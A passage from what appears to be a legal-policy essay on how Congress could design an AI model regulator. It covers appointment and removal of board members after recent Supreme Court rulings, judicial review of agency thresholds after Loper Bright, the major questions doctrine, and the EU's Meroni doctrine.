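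For other cases, Congress could let the board run tests and recommend action, while the department issued subpoenas, brought charges and imposed penalties. This would avoid most of the dispute between the circuits, though the department would need enough specialists to judge the board's recommendations. If Congress wanted the board to keep some enforcement powers, it could give the department the same powers over the board that the SEC has over FINRA, and suspend the board's penalties until the department had ruled. Congress should put these safeguards in the statute, because the Fifth Circuit might not let the department add them by regulation.

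Moving the fines to the department would create a different risk. In March 2026 the Fifth Circuit held that the FTC could not decide deceptive-advertising claims in its own internal proceedings, because Article III of the Constitution reserves such disputes for the courts, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Intuit Inc. v. FTC*. Lawyers at the Pacific Legal Foundation raise a related objection to the racing law, that people facing crushing fines should have a jury. A developer facing a $20 million fine would probably raise both points. Congress could address them by requiring the department to sue in federal court to collect large fines, while letting it keep the power to order a short emergency suspension.

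## How independent of the President an expert body may be

Private boards are legally vulnerable when no agency controls them, so the safest designs so far give a government department the final decision on the score. A legislature that distrusted politicians' judgement could instead make the nine specialists federal officials, give them fixed terms and forbid the President to dismiss them without a stated cause. Congress has set up dozens of agencies in roughly this way since 1887. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the commissioners of one such agency, the FTC, could not keep their protection against dismissal. The Court's reasoning applies to almost any body that makes binding rules.

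### Who counts as an officer

The Constitution's Appointments Clause sets out who may appoint Officers of the United States. The President nominates principal officers, such as cabinet secretaries, and the Senate must consent. Inferior officers work under a superior other than the President, and Congress may let the President alone, a court or a department head appoint them. The clause does not cover ordinary employees, who include most government scientists and engineers.

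The Supreme Court distinguished officers from employees in *Lucia v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2018). An officer holds a continuing position established by law and exercises significant authority. The SEC's administrative law judges met both conditions, because they took testimony, ruled on evidence and drafted decisions that included penalties. SEC staff had chosen the judge in Lucia's case, but only the commission had that power. The Court gave Lucia a new hearing before a different judge.

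The nine specialists would also be officers if they sat permanently and set a binding score. A developer fined for exceeding that score could challenge how they took office, even if the score was sensible.

| Position | Example in an AI law | Who appoints | May Congress restrict dismissal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal officer | Member of a board whose score no other official can reject | The President, with the Senate's consent | Not if the officer exercises executive power, with an exception for the Federal Reserve |
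| Inferior officer | Member of a board whose score a cabinet secretary can reject | The President, a court or a department head, as Congress chooses | Older cases allow it for officers with limited duties who make no policy |
| Employee | Engineer who runs the capability tests | The agency | Yes, though the 2026 ruling has raised doubts |

Whether an officer is principal or inferior depends mainly on whether a superior can dismiss the officer and overrule the officer's decisions. The Amtrak arbitrator did not qualify as an inferior officer because nobody could review the arbitrator's ruling. In 2025 the Supreme Court applied the same test to a panel of medical experts.

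### The medical panel that binds insurers

The Department of Health and Human Services created the US Preventive Services Task Force in 1984 to make evidence-based recommendations about preventive care. Congress later made some of these recommendations binding on insurers. After a waiting period of at least a year, insurers must cover any service the panel grades A or B, without charging the patient (Quimbee's case summary, *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management, Inc.*).

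Braidwood Management and other objectors to the coverage rules argued that the members were principal officers, whom the President had to nominate. Their argument had some support in the statute, where Congress had said that the members and their recommendations should be independent and, as far as practicable, free of political pressure. If nobody may pressure the members, it is hard to see who their superior is.

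The Supreme Court rejected this argument by six votes to three in *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management, Inc.* (2025). According to the Harvard Law Review, Justice Kavanaugh's reasoning had two main steps. The Secretary of Health and Human Services appoints the members and, because no statute restricts their removal, can dismiss them at will. The Secretary can also review a recommendation during the waiting period and stop it from taking effect. The members therefore answer to the Secretary, who answers to the President, so they are inferior officers.

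Justice Thomas, joined by Justices Alito and Gorsuch, dissented. He thought the members were principal officers and that, in any case, Congress had never clearly given the Secretary the power to appoint them.

The Court read the promise of independence narrowly. According to the Federalist Society's summary, members may still "exercise independent judgment in formulating initial recommendations". But a Secretary who dislikes a grade can block it, or dismiss the members and appoint others who may grade the service differently. Letting the experts reach their own conclusion first has some value, because a Secretary who overrules them has to do so after they have spoken. It gives less protection against members censoring themselves to keep their seats.

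Congress could copy this arrangement for AI by letting the Secretary of Commerce appoint and dismiss the board's nine members and block the cutoff score they set. The waiting period would need to be much shorter than a year, or a developer could sell a dangerous model for months after the board had voted to ban it. When the health secretary blocks a recommendation, insurers avoid a new duty, whereas if the Commerce Secretary blocked a cut in the cutoff from 70 to 60, models scoring between those figures would stay on sale.

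### Why Congress protected experts from dismissal

Congress protected the leaders of some agencies from removal to prevent this kind of dependence. The usual statute let the President dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Early supporters, including Woodrow Wilson and the legal scholar James Landis, wanted specialists to run complex programmes without worrying about the next election. Congress often added long, staggered terms and limited how many members could come from one party.

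The Supreme Court approved the plan in *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935. President Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative member of the FTC, without giving a cause. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for his unpaid salary. The Court ruled unanimously for the executor. It reasoned that nobody who serves at another's pleasure can be relied on to resist that person's wishes. It also described the FTC's work as "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial", and therefore outside the President's executive power.

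Humphrey was a poor example of the neutral expert, as Gorsuch has pointed out. He was a former congressman with close ties to lumber companies that the FTC had investigated, and he owed his seat largely to party loyalty. Removal protection shielded whoever held the office, expert or not.

### The end of Humphrey's Executor

When President Trump returned to office in January 2025, the FTC had three Democratic members and two Republicans. The Democratic chair resigned, and in March Trump dismissed the other two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. He did not accuse them of neglect or misconduct. Slaughter sued and won in the trial court, which considered itself bound by the 1935 precedent.

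The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the President in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). Chief Justice Roberts began with the text of Article II, which gives "the executive Power" to a single President and makes him responsible for the faithful execution of the laws. Roberts reasoned that because the President cannot do this alone, other officers exercise his power for him, and he must be able to dismiss those he no longer trusts. Otherwise, on this reasoning, voters could not know whom to blame for a bad decision.

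The Constitution does not mention dismissal, so Roberts relied heavily on history. In 1789 the First Congress debated who could dismiss the heads of the new departments and chose wording that assumed the President already had the power. In *Myers*, a 1926 case about a postmaster, the Supreme Court struck down a law that required the Senate's consent to a dismissal.

Roberts then rejected the categories the Court had used in 1935 to uphold the FTC's independence. An agency exercises executive power, he wrote, whenever it carries out Congress's instructions "against private parties". The FTC does so when it issues binding rules, investigates businesses, decides cases against them, and sues in federal court. The Court overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, except that a body with no executive power need not be under the President's control.

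The AI board's mandate is valid under the nondelegation doctrine only because choosing a limit of 70 counts as carrying out a statute. If the board relies on that argument when a developer challenges the mandate, it cannot call the same work legislative when the President dismisses a member, even though choosing the limit looks more like writing a law than enforcing one.

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson, dissented. She argued that the Constitution's silence on dismissing officers leaves the question to Congress and the President, who had agreed for about 140 years to commissions whose members were protected from dismissal without cause. She said the First Congress decided only that the President could dismiss officers, and did not consider whether a statute could require him to have a reason. She also distinguished the postmaster's case, in which Congress had given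 the Senate a share of the decision, whereas the FTC's statute left the decision with the President and limited his reasons.

Roberts answered that if the power to dismiss comes from the Constitution, Congress cannot restrict it in either way. He added that on Slaughter's view Congress could put the Environmental Protection Agency or the Department of Commerce beyond the President's control. Sotomayor replied that Congress had not done this in the 90 years when the precedent might have allowed it.

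The dissenters have a good point about 1789, because a debate over whether a power exists need not settle whether a statute can limit it. The 1935 decision was harder for them to defend. Neither they nor Slaughter defended its premise that the FTC exercises no executive power, so the dissenters had to justify the result on other grounds.

Gorsuch joined the majority but worried that the President now controls the broad powers Congress gave agencies to make rules and decide cases. Congress may have granted those powers because it believed the agencies' leaders would be independent, and it would probably need a two-thirds majority in both houses to take them back over a veto. Gorsuch therefore wants courts to enforce the nondelegation doctrine more strictly. Kavanaugh had treated a stricter test as an alternative to presidential control, but Gorsuch wants both. Putting the AI board under the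 President would therefore not satisfy him if its mandate were vague.

### What the ruling leaves open

The decision directly concerns only the FTC, but Sotomayor expects it to affect dozens of commissions, including the nuclear regulator and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which approves the electricity grid's reliability standards. The majority said it was not ruling on specialised courts such as the Tax Court, or on bodies whose powers are only "of an investigative and informative nature".

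The ruling also did not directly address inferior officers. Earlier cases let Congress protect some of them from removal if they had limited duties and made no policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) points out that the Court's broad account of presidential power puts those cases in question. The same uncertainty applies to administrative law judges and the civil service. Separately from the ruling, a 2026 regulation moved tens of thousands of federal positions into a category without the usual job protection, according to Gorsuch. An AI regulator's testing staff could have less job protection than their predecessors if the government classed their jobs as policy work.

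Somin (2026) argues in *Can Trump v. Slaughter be Used to Challenge the Continued Legality of Executive Agencies* that some agencies that lose their removal protection may be open to challenge in their entirety, because Congress might never have created them without independence. The Supreme Court has usually struck down only the invalid protection and left the rest of the statute in force. It did not decide this question for the FTC, and the law firm Paul Weiss (2026) expects companies to raise it when they challenge the rules and penalties of formerly independent agencies.

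### Why the Federal Reserve kept its protection

On the same day, the Court let Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, stay in office. Trump had tried to dismiss her in August 2025 over an allegation that she committed mortgage fraud before joining the Federal Reserve. The statute lets the President remove a governor only "for cause". In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), five justices held that Cook was entitled to an explanation of the evidence and a chance to respond before losing her job. They did not decide whether the allegation was true or would justify dismissing her.

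Roberts was responding to Thomas, who, unlike the government, did not accept that the protection was constitutional. The founding generation feared that even a suspicion of political control would ruin confidence in a national bank. Congress therefore put the First Bank of the United States, chartered in 1791, under directors who answered to private shareholders. Shareholders also chose 20 of the 25 directors of the Second Bank, chartered in 1816. Roberts concluded that the Federal Reserve continues this tradition of keeping monetary policy away from politicians, although it is far more powerful than either bank.

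Thomas objected that the early banks had no governmental power and, unlike the Federal Reserve, did not regulate other banks. His argument is strong under the test in *Slaughter*, because the Federal Reserve also enforces statutes against private parties. The exception depends more on the central bank's history than on a difference in the kind of power it exercises.

That leaves little room for a new AI body. Its supporters could argue that politicians who set AI limits, like those who set interest rates, would be tempted to take a short-term gain and leave the damage to their successors. They could also quote Roberts's remark that the tradition need not stay "trapped in amber". But the principle he drew from the early banks concerns monetary policy, and no comparable tradition exists for the safety of new technology. Congress also could not simply give the job to the Federal Reserve, because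 the Supreme Court warned in a footnote that its ruling does not cover extra regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy".

### Accountability against insulation

The majority in *Slaughter* considered independence partly an illusion, because agencies outside the President's control remain exposed to politics and often become more responsive to Congress. Roberts cited a 2001 article by Kagan, one of the dissenters, for this point. If nine unelected specialists set the AI limit too low and kept a useful medical model off the market, voters would have no obvious way to replace them, but a President who could dismiss them would have to answer for their decision.

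Sotomayor replied that accountability is one of several constitutional values, which also include stability and impartial administration. Officials have a reason to please a President who can fire them at any time, and the President could use them to reward friends and punish enemies. For example, a President might want the AI limit raised from 70 to 80 because a favoured company's model scored 78, or because a popular product was due before an election. Gorsuch voted with the majority but thought a President could now direct several agencies at once against a business that had fallen out of favour.

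The case for political accountability is strongest for decisions about how much danger the public should accept, because expertise cannot answer that question, and weaker for reports of what a test found. Voters gain nothing when an official can dismiss a scientist for reporting that a model scored 74. Current law gives Congress more room to protect that scientist from dismissal than to protect the board member who sets the limit.

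### Three versions of the nine-member board

Suppose Congress gives the nine members seven-year terms, lets them set a binding score and allows the President to dismiss them only for neglect or misconduct. Under *Slaughter*, that protection from dismissal is invalid. The President could dismiss all nine the day after they chose a score of 70 and nominate people who preferred 80. A court would probably strike down only the protection, leaving the President in direct control of a board whose score is still binding. To avoid that, Congress could provide that the score becomes advisory whenever the members lose their protection. The seven-year terms could stay, but the Supreme Court explained in Cook's case that a term without protection only limits how long a member may serve.

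If the President can dismiss the board's nine members at will, the board's legal position is strong, provided the members are properly appointed. If no other official can reject their score, the President must nominate them and the Senate must confirm them. If the Commerce Secretary appoints them, the Secretary needs the same powers over the board that the health secretary has over the medical panel.

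Congress can still use procedural rules to slow political interference. The Congressional Research Service suggests supermajority votes and quorums, which set a minimum number of members for any decision. If changing the score took six votes out of nine, a President who wanted 80 might have to replace several members, and the Senate would have to confirm each replacement. A quorum is riskier because vacancies can leave a board unable to act. The FTC had only two of its five members left when the Court ruled. If a nine-member AI board with a quorum of six lost four members, an existing limit of 70 would remain in force, but the board could not lower it when new dangers appeared. If the board had not yet set a score, there would be no limit unless Congress had written a temporary one into the statute.

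Members of a purely advisory panel could probably be protected from removal by the President, because they would lack the authority that makes someone an officer. The majority in *Slaughter* said Congress may set up independent bodies to help with its own work. A panel that tested models and reported the results to Congress would fit that description, though its position would be less certain if it could force developers to hand over their models. The Court counted the FTC's investigations of businesses as executive power, but it also accepted that some investigation only assists Congress.

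The panel would have to stay advisory in substance. If the statute banned any model that the panel reported as dangerous, the report would bind developers much as an A or B grade binds insurers, even if Congress called it advisory. Congress could instead require the Commerce Secretary to publish the panel's findings and give reasons for departing from them, as the EPA must do with its ozone advisers. The Secretary could then reject the panel's recommendation but could not remove the scientists who made it.

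## How courts review an agency's thresholds since Loper Bright

Suppose the Commerce Secretary has a valid mandate from Congress and sets the AI threshold at 70. A developer whose model scored 74 can still sue over the threshold itself. It might argue that the statute does not cover this kind of model, or that the evidence supported a limit of 80. Judges now decide the first argument for themselves, but they still defer considerably to the Secretary on the second.

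### Chevron's two steps

Between 1984 and 2024, courts gave agencies leeway on both arguments. The Supreme Court created this approach in *Chevron*, a case about the Clean Air Act, which required permits for new or modified "stationary sources" of air pollution. The EPA let states treat a whole factory as one source, so a company could install a new boiler without a permit if it cut emissions elsewhere on the site. An environmental group argued that each boiler was a separate source.

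The Court upheld the EPA's reading in two steps:

1. Judges first asked whether Congress had directly answered the question in dispute. If it had, they enforced its answer.
2. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, they accepted any permissible reading the agency offered, even if they would have read the statute differently.

Lawyers called this Chevron deference. The Court later justified it by presuming that when Congress leaves an ambiguity in a statute that an agency administers, Congress wants the agency to resolve the ambiguity. An agency could also replace one permissible reading with another. For example, one administration could have read a ban on the "release" of AI models to cover use inside a company, the next could have read it to exclude such use, and courts might have upheld both readings.

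### The court's own best reading

*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) arose after the federal fisheries agency required some herring boat owners to pay for monitors who sailed with them. Congress had allowed the agency to require monitors but had not said whether owners in that fishery had to pay. Fishing companies sued and lost in two appeals courts, both of which applied the *Chevron* framework. Six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court then overruled *Chevron* and left the question of payment to the lower courts.

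Chief Justice Roberts based the Loper Bright decision on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the general statute on how agencies act and how courts review them. The Act requires the reviewing court to "decide all relevant questions of law". The same section requires courts to be deferential about agencies' policy choices and findings of fact, but it has no such requirement for questions of law. Roberts inferred that judges must use their own judgement on what a statute means.

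Chief Justice Roberts also rejected *Chevron*'s presumption that Congress intends agencies to resolve ambiguities in the statutes they administer. An ambiguity may be an accident, or Congress may not have considered the question, and neither possibility suggests that Congress chose the agency to answer it. Judges look for the best reading of an unclear statute when no agency is involved. Roberts thought they should do the same when one is, writing of an agency's interpretation that "if it is not the best, it is not permissible".

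The government had argued that agencies know their subjects better than judges do. Roberts replied that courts regularly deal with technical statutes, with the help of briefs from well-informed parties. Judges may also consult the agency's view. Under *Skidmore*, a 1944 case, the weight they give that view depends on how thoroughly the agency considered the question, how well it reasoned and how consistent it has been. Lawyers call this Skidmore respect. The agency's view does not bind a judge, but it can persuade one, especially when it rests on facts within the agency's expertise.

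Justice Kagan, dissenting, listed questions that she thought Congress would rather leave to agencies, such as when a chain of amino acids counts as a "protein" under a law on biological medicines. The Food and Drug Administration requires more than 40 amino acids, a number that a judge is unlikely to find in a dictionary definition of "protein". Under Roberts's approach, the easiest way to defend such a threshold is to show that Congress gave the agency the power to set it.

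### The latitude that agencies keep

Many people have taken *Loper Bright* to mean that agencies no longer get any latitude. The law professors Hickman and Wildermuth, in *Harmonizing Delegation and Deference After Loper Bright*, cite early commentators who called it a death knell for agencies' ability to regulate. They answer with two paragraphs of the opinion, in which Roberts accepted that the best reading of a statute may be that Congress gave the agency a choice. He described three ways in which Congress does this:

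- It may tell an agency to define a term. For example, it requires nuclear operators to report defects that could create a "substantial safety hazard", and it told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to define that phrase.
- It may let an agency fill in the details of a scheme.
- It may limit an agency with a flexible word such as "reasonable" or "appropriate". For example, it told the EPA to regulate certain power-plant emissions if the agency found this "appropriate and necessary".

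Under any of these kinds of statute, the court still decides how far the agency's power extends. Within those limits, it asks only whether the agency reasoned sensibly.

Courts usually judge whether an agency reasoned sensibly by the test in *State Farm* (1983), a Supreme Court case about car safety. An agency fails the test if it relies on factors that Congress did not want it to consider, ignores an important part of the problem, or gives an explanation that contradicts the evidence. In that case, the government had required either airbags or automatic seat belts, then dropped the rule because carmakers planned to fit automatic belts that passengers could easily detach. The Court set aside the decision to drop the rule because the government had never considered requiring airbags alone.

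Judges defer most to an agency when it makes a scientific prediction at the edge of current knowledge. In another 1983 case, the Supreme Court accepted the nuclear regulator's assumption that buried waste would release no radiation, although the regulator admitted this was uncertain. The Court repeated the principle in a 2025 case about the environmental review of a railway in Utah. A forecast of how much an AI model scoring 70 would help someone build a weapon is much the same kind of prediction.

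The developer's lawsuit could therefore involve several standards of review at once.

| Dispute | How a court would review the agency's answer |
|---|---|
| Does "release" cover use inside the company? | The court decides afresh, though the agency's view may persuade it |
| May the agency count job losses as a harm? | The court decides afresh, though the agency's view may persuade it |
| Did the model really score 74? | The court accepts the finding if the evidence supports it |
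| Should the limit be 70 or 65? | If Congress gave the agency this choice, the court accepts a reasonable explanation |

### Fuel economy and card fees

The Eighth Circuit has struck down two numerical rules since *Loper Bright*. In both cases the challengers objected to what the agency had counted when it calculated the number.

The first rule concerned how electric cars count toward fuel economy standards. Carmakers must meet an average fuel economy, measured in miles per gallon, across the vehicles they sell. Electric cars use no petrol, so the Department of Energy converts their electricity use into an equivalent figure. For years its formula included a multiplier of about 6.67, called the fuel content factor, which encouraged carmakers to build electric cars. With the multiplier, a car that used 250 watt-hours per mile was rated at 328 miles per gallon instead of about 49. In 2024 the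 department decided to phase the multiplier out by the 2030 model year.

In *Iowa v. Wright* (2025), the court agreed with Iowa and other states that the department had no power to use the multiplier, even during the transition. Congress had listed the factors on which the department could base the conversion, such as the efficiency of power generation and the scarcity of the fuels that power stations burn. The multiplier was not on the list, and the department had borrowed it from the law's treatment of other alternative fuels.

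The second rule limits the fee that a shop's bank pays to the customer's bank on a debit card purchase. In 2010, Congress told the Federal Reserve to make these fees "reasonable and proportional" to the cost of the transaction, and the Federal Reserve set a cap of 21 cents, plus small additions. Americans made about 37.6 billion debit card payments in 2009, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of North Dakota (2025), so a one-cent difference in the fee could be worth up to $376 million a year.

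Congress had also said which costs matter. It told the Federal Reserve to distinguish the "incremental cost" of authorising, clearing or settling a particular transaction from costs that are not specific to one transaction (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). The Federal Reserve decided that there was a third category, costs that were specific to a transaction but did not fit the first description, and let banks recover those too. Corner Post, a North Dakota truck stop, sued. The trial judge relied on *Loper Bright* and held that the Federal Reserve had no authority to include the third category, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *ND District Court Invalidates Longstanding Debit Card Interchange Rule* (2025).

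On 26 October 2026, three Eighth Circuit judges unanimously upheld a ruling in favour of a North Dakota truck stop. They found that the Federal Reserve's rule let banks recover expenses such as labour, technology infrastructure and fraud prevention, and charge the same amount on every transaction regardless of its cost (KFGO, *Appeals court upholds ruling in favor of North Dakota truck stop*, 2026). In their view, the Federal Reserve had left out things that Congress told it to consider and counted things that Congress told it to ignore. It must rewrite the rule, but the order will not take effect until it has had a chance to appeal.

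The Federal Reserve lost even though "reasonable" is one of Roberts's examples of a word that gives an agency flexibility. Which costs it could count was a question of law. If it had counted only the permitted costs, it might have defended choosing 21 cents rather than 18 as a matter of judgement.

The answer to that question was less obvious than the unanimous vote suggests. At the hearing in May, one judge said the case would probably depend on the definition of incremental costs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed's Debit Card Swipe Fee Appeal Hinges on Permitted Bank Costs* (2026). The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, argued in a brief supporting the Federal Reserve that economists include some fixed costs in the term. The D.C. Circuit had upheld the cap in 2014 under *Chevron*. In 2025, after *Loper Bright* overruled *Chevron*, a federal judge in Kentucky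 also upheld it, as the ABA Banking Journal reported, so judges who each look for the single best reading can evidently find different ones. The Sixth Circuit was due to hear a second challenge to the fee rules in October 2026, according to Pizzolato's *Debit fee battle 'huge looming threat' to large retail banks* (2026).

A list of harms and factors helps an AI statute supply an intelligible principle, but it also limits the agency, which must keep its calculation within the list. Developers can cite the list to challenge a threshold based on anything else.

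An AI threshold could also face such a challenge long after the agency set it. Corner Post opened in 2018, seven years after the Federal Reserve adopted its rule, and the government argued that the six-year deadline for suing had passed. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that the six years begin when a rule first harms the challenger. A developer founded in 2035 could therefore challenge a threshold set in 2027. Congress could prevent this by setting a shorter deadline in the AI statute, as it has done for many rules under the Clean Air Act.

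### How agencies have fared in the lower courts

*Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* (Goodwin and Holm, 2026) contains the most detailed count of cases so far. It was written for the Center for Progressive Reform, a group that favours strong regulation. Goodwin and Holm examined 91 lower-court cases from the first 14 months after *Loper Bright* in which judges applied at least part of that decision's approach. They counted a case as a win for the agency if the court accepted the agency's reading of the statute, even if it rejected the rule for another reason.

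| How the court resolved the case | Cases | Agency wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier decision under *Chevron* had settled the meaning | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| The statute was unambiguous | 19 | 4 | 21% |
| Congress had given the agency discretion | 18 | 16 | 89% |
| The court chose the best reading of some other ambiguous term | 49 | 27 | 55% |
| All cases | 91 | 52 | 57% |

The first row reflects the statement in *Loper Bright* that past decisions upholding particular rules under *Chevron* remain good law. No AI threshold has that protection. Courts considered the *Skidmore* factors in only 15 of the 49 cases in the fourth row. Agencies won eight of those 15 (53%), about the same rate as in the other 34.

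A 2017 study by the legal scholars Barnett and Walker found that agencies won 77.4% of the time when courts applied *Chevron* and 56% when they applied *Skidmore*. The overall rate of 57% is lower than the *Chevron* figure, but some of the difference may come from the mix of cases, because challengers now have more reason to sue over weak agency readings of statutes that *Chevron* used to protect.

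The 89% figure is encouraging for an agency with an express power to set a threshold, but it comes from only 18 cases and doesn't show that discretion caused the wins. The categories partly reflect the outcome, because a judge who finds that Congress left a choice to the agency has already accepted much of the agency's case, and a judge who thinks the agency is plainly wrong is likely to call the statute unambiguous.

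Ryan Mulvey, who worked on the fishing companies' briefs in *Loper Bright*, has criticised the research in posts for the Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2026), a group that campaigns for less regulation. He points out that nearly 3,000 federal trial court decisions had cited *Loper Bright* by October 2026, though he accepts that many probably did not apply it in substance. The foundation had already argued in *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026) that one would expect agencies to win less often if judges had resumed deciding the law for themselves.

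Mulvey was also responding to a second report from the Center for Progressive Reform, published in October. It suggested that judges' politics affect how they use the new approach. Republican judges called the statute unambiguous in 12 of 39 cases (31%) about Democratic administrations' readings and in 3 of 14 cases (21%) about Republican administrations' readings. This is weak evidence of bias, because one more such case in the smaller group would have raised its rate to 29%.

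### Which words give an agency a choice

Agencies do much better when a court finds that a statute gives them discretion, so both sides now argue over which phrases create it. Hickman and Wildermuth think courts should begin with the provision that gives the agency power to make rules before turning to the disputed word. They sort these provisions into three groups. A specific grant directs the agency to a particular task, such as setting a maximum score. A general or "housekeeping" grant lets it make whatever rules it needs to carry out the statute. A hybrid grant has features of both. Under their approach, courts would review rules made under specific and hybrid grants for reasonableness. For rules made under a general grant, judges would interpret the statute themselves and might give the agency Skidmore respect.

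Mulvey reads *Loper Bright* more narrowly. He objects to judges looking for ambiguity and then asking whether it gives the agency discretion, because he thinks this brings *Chevron* back. Where Congress has expressly delegated a choice, he wants judges to define the limits of that choice closely, which in his view "leaves little room for deference to an agency". He also warns against treating housekeeping provisions as a power to make new law.

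The two sides nearly agree on housekeeping provisions, since Hickman and Wildermuth would also give an agency no deference there. They differ more on how narrowly a judge should define the limits of a specific grant. Suppose Congress tells the Secretary to set the score "requisite to protect the public from serious harm". Under Hickman and Wildermuth's approach, the court would turn fairly quickly to the Secretary's reasons for choosing 70. A judge who shared Mulvey's view might first hold that "serious harm" means probable physical injury, which could rule out much of the evidence the Secretary relied on.

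Roberts's opinion supports Hickman and Wildermuth's view that discretion survives, because he named the kinds of wording that create it. But he also told judges to enforce the outer limits of any discretion, and the card-fee case shows how much can depend on where those limits are. In 2025, the Eighth Circuit had similarly decided the extent of the FCC's discretion without deferring to the agency, in a dispute over media ownership rules, according to Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Eight Circuit Applies Loper Bright in FCC Quadrennial Review Dispute* (2025).

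The Supreme Court may say more in *Beaird v. United States*, which it heard in October 2026. The case concerns whether judges must accept the US Sentencing Commission's commentary on its own guidelines. According to Mulvey's account of the hearing, Justice Gorsuch asked how anyone could defend treating a statute's silence as a delegation. Most of the justices who discussed *Loper Bright* doubted that it mattered here, partly because the sentencing guidelines are advisory. The ruling may therefore do little to settle the argument about binding rules.

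### The major questions doctrine

In an ordinary case, a judge looks for the best reading of the statute without favouring either side. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of great economic or political significance must show that Congress clearly authorised it, and a plausible reading of the statute is not enough.

The leading case is *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Clean Air Act told the EPA to base emission limits for existing power plants on the "best system of emission reduction". The agency had usually understood this to mean measures a plant could take to run more cleanly. In 2015 it decided that the best system included moving electricity generation from coal to gas, wind and solar. It expected coal's share of generation to fall from 38% in 2014 to 27% in 2030.

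Roberts, writing for six justices, held that the phrase was too vague to give the EPA so much power over the country's energy supply. He noted that the agency had found this power in a rarely used part of the Act, and that Congress had repeatedly declined to pass a similar programme. Kagan argued in dissent that Congress had chosen broad words so that the EPA could deal with new problems, and that moving generation to cleaner sources was a "system of emission reduction" in the ordinary sense.

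The Court considered the major questions doctrine again in February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*. A 1977 law lets the President "regulate" imports during a national emergency, and President Trump had used it to impose tariffs on goods from most of the world. Six justices held that the law did not authorise tariffs. Only three of them, Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett, relied on the doctrine. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. Kavanaugh, joined by Thomas and Alito, dissented and argued that the doctrine does not apply to foreign affairs.

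If a President or agency used an old, general law to ban AI models, some justices would therefore demand clear authorisation, and others might find the ban unauthorised by reading the law's words in context. A new statute that expressly allowed a ban on releasing models above a set score would avoid most of this difficulty. The major questions doctrine could still apply if the agency later stretched that power, for example by ordering companies to stop training large models altogether.

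### The same score under three statutes

Suppose the Commerce Secretary bans the release of any model that scores above 70, and a developer whose model scores 74 sues. The result depends heavily on what Congress wrote.

In the first version, Congress bans the release of any model above "the limit set by the Secretary" and tells the Secretary to set the limit "requisite to protect the public from serious harm". This is a specific grant. The court would decide what counts as serious harm, then review the Secretary's reasons. If trials with volunteers found that dangerous help from models rose sharply at a score of about 75, and the Secretary chose 70 to leave a margin for error, a court would very probably uphold the limit, even if the developer's experts preferred 73. It would probably not uphold the limit if the Secretary had ignored good evidence that the test does not predict real danger.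 If Congress had defined serious harm as death or injury and the Secretary had also counted lost jobs, the limit could fail for the same reason as the card-fee cap.

In the second version, Congress bans the release of any "dangerous model" and adds only that the Secretary may make rules to carry out the statute. The Secretary then issues a rule that a model is dangerous if it scores above 70. The court has to decide for itself what "dangerous" means. The developer could argue that its model is safe in the ordinary sense of the word whatever it scored, and the Secretary's view would matter only as far as it persuaded the judge. A court could treat a score above 70 as useful evidence of danger without accepting it as the legal threshold. Congress could greatly strengthen the Secretary's position by adding "as defined by the Secretary" after "dangerous model".

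In the third version, Congress has passed no AI law, and the Secretary relies on an old statute that allows the department to "regulate the sale of computer programs" to keep them reliable. The Secretary would probably lose, no matter how good the evidence for 70 was. The developer would cite the power-plant and tariff cases, and a judge could rule without reviewing the choice of 70. Kavanaugh's dissent suggests that the Secretary might win some votes for a limit on selling models abroad.

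If the developer won, the court would also have to decide whether the limit stayed in force while the Secretary wrote a new one. In the card-fee case, the judges left the old cap in place during the appeal, so shops kept paying the higher fees. If a court cancelled an AI limit at once, the developer could publish its model the same day, and nobody could recall the downloaded copies. Congress could provide in the statute that a limit stays in force for a fixed period after a court rejects it, to give the Secretary time to replace it.

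## What EU agencies may decide: the Meroni doctrine

Under the Meroni doctrine, which comes from a 1950s dispute about scrap metal, an EU agency may apply criteria set by the EU's legislature (the European Parliament and a Council of national ministers), but may not make the main policy choices itself. The US Congress can tell an agency to set a limit "requisite" to protect the public, and leave it to decide how much danger is too much. The EU's legislature could not safely give an EU agency the same instruction.

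### The scrap levy

The European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the EU, was short of scrap iron for its steelworks. Imported scrap cost more than local scrap. To stop local prices from rising to the import price, the High Authority, the Community's executive, made all steel companies share the cost of the imports. Two bodies set up under private law in Brussels ran the scheme and set the rate that companies paid.

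Meroni, a medium-sized Italian steel business, did not pay the levy, and the High Authority issued enforceable orders for the money. Meroni asked the Court of Justice to annul them, arguing that nobody had properly explained how the Brussels bodies had calculated the amount. *Meroni Behind the Scenes* (Patrin, 2021) reconstructs the arguments from the court's archives. Meroni also alleged that large Italian steel companies dominated the Brussels bodies and that the levy fell hardest on small firms. The American coal cases raised a similar fear.

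The High Authority badly damaged its case with its first defence, telling the Court that it adopted the figures from Brussels "without being able to add anything thereto". Companies could not challenge the private bodies in court, so accepting this defence would have left nobody responsible for the figures. In a later filing, the High Authority argued that the bodies had only applied criteria it had laid down. The Court paid little attention to this argument.

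In *Meroni v High Authority* (1958), the Court annulled the orders and set conditions for any delegation:

- **No more power than the delegator has:** The High Authority had to give reasons for its decisions and defend them in court. The Brussels bodies had neither duty, so they were freer than the High Authority itself.
- **An express decision:** Courts will not presume that an institution has delegated a power.
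- **Only "clearly defined executive powers":** A court must be able to review their use strictly, against objective criteria that the delegator has set.

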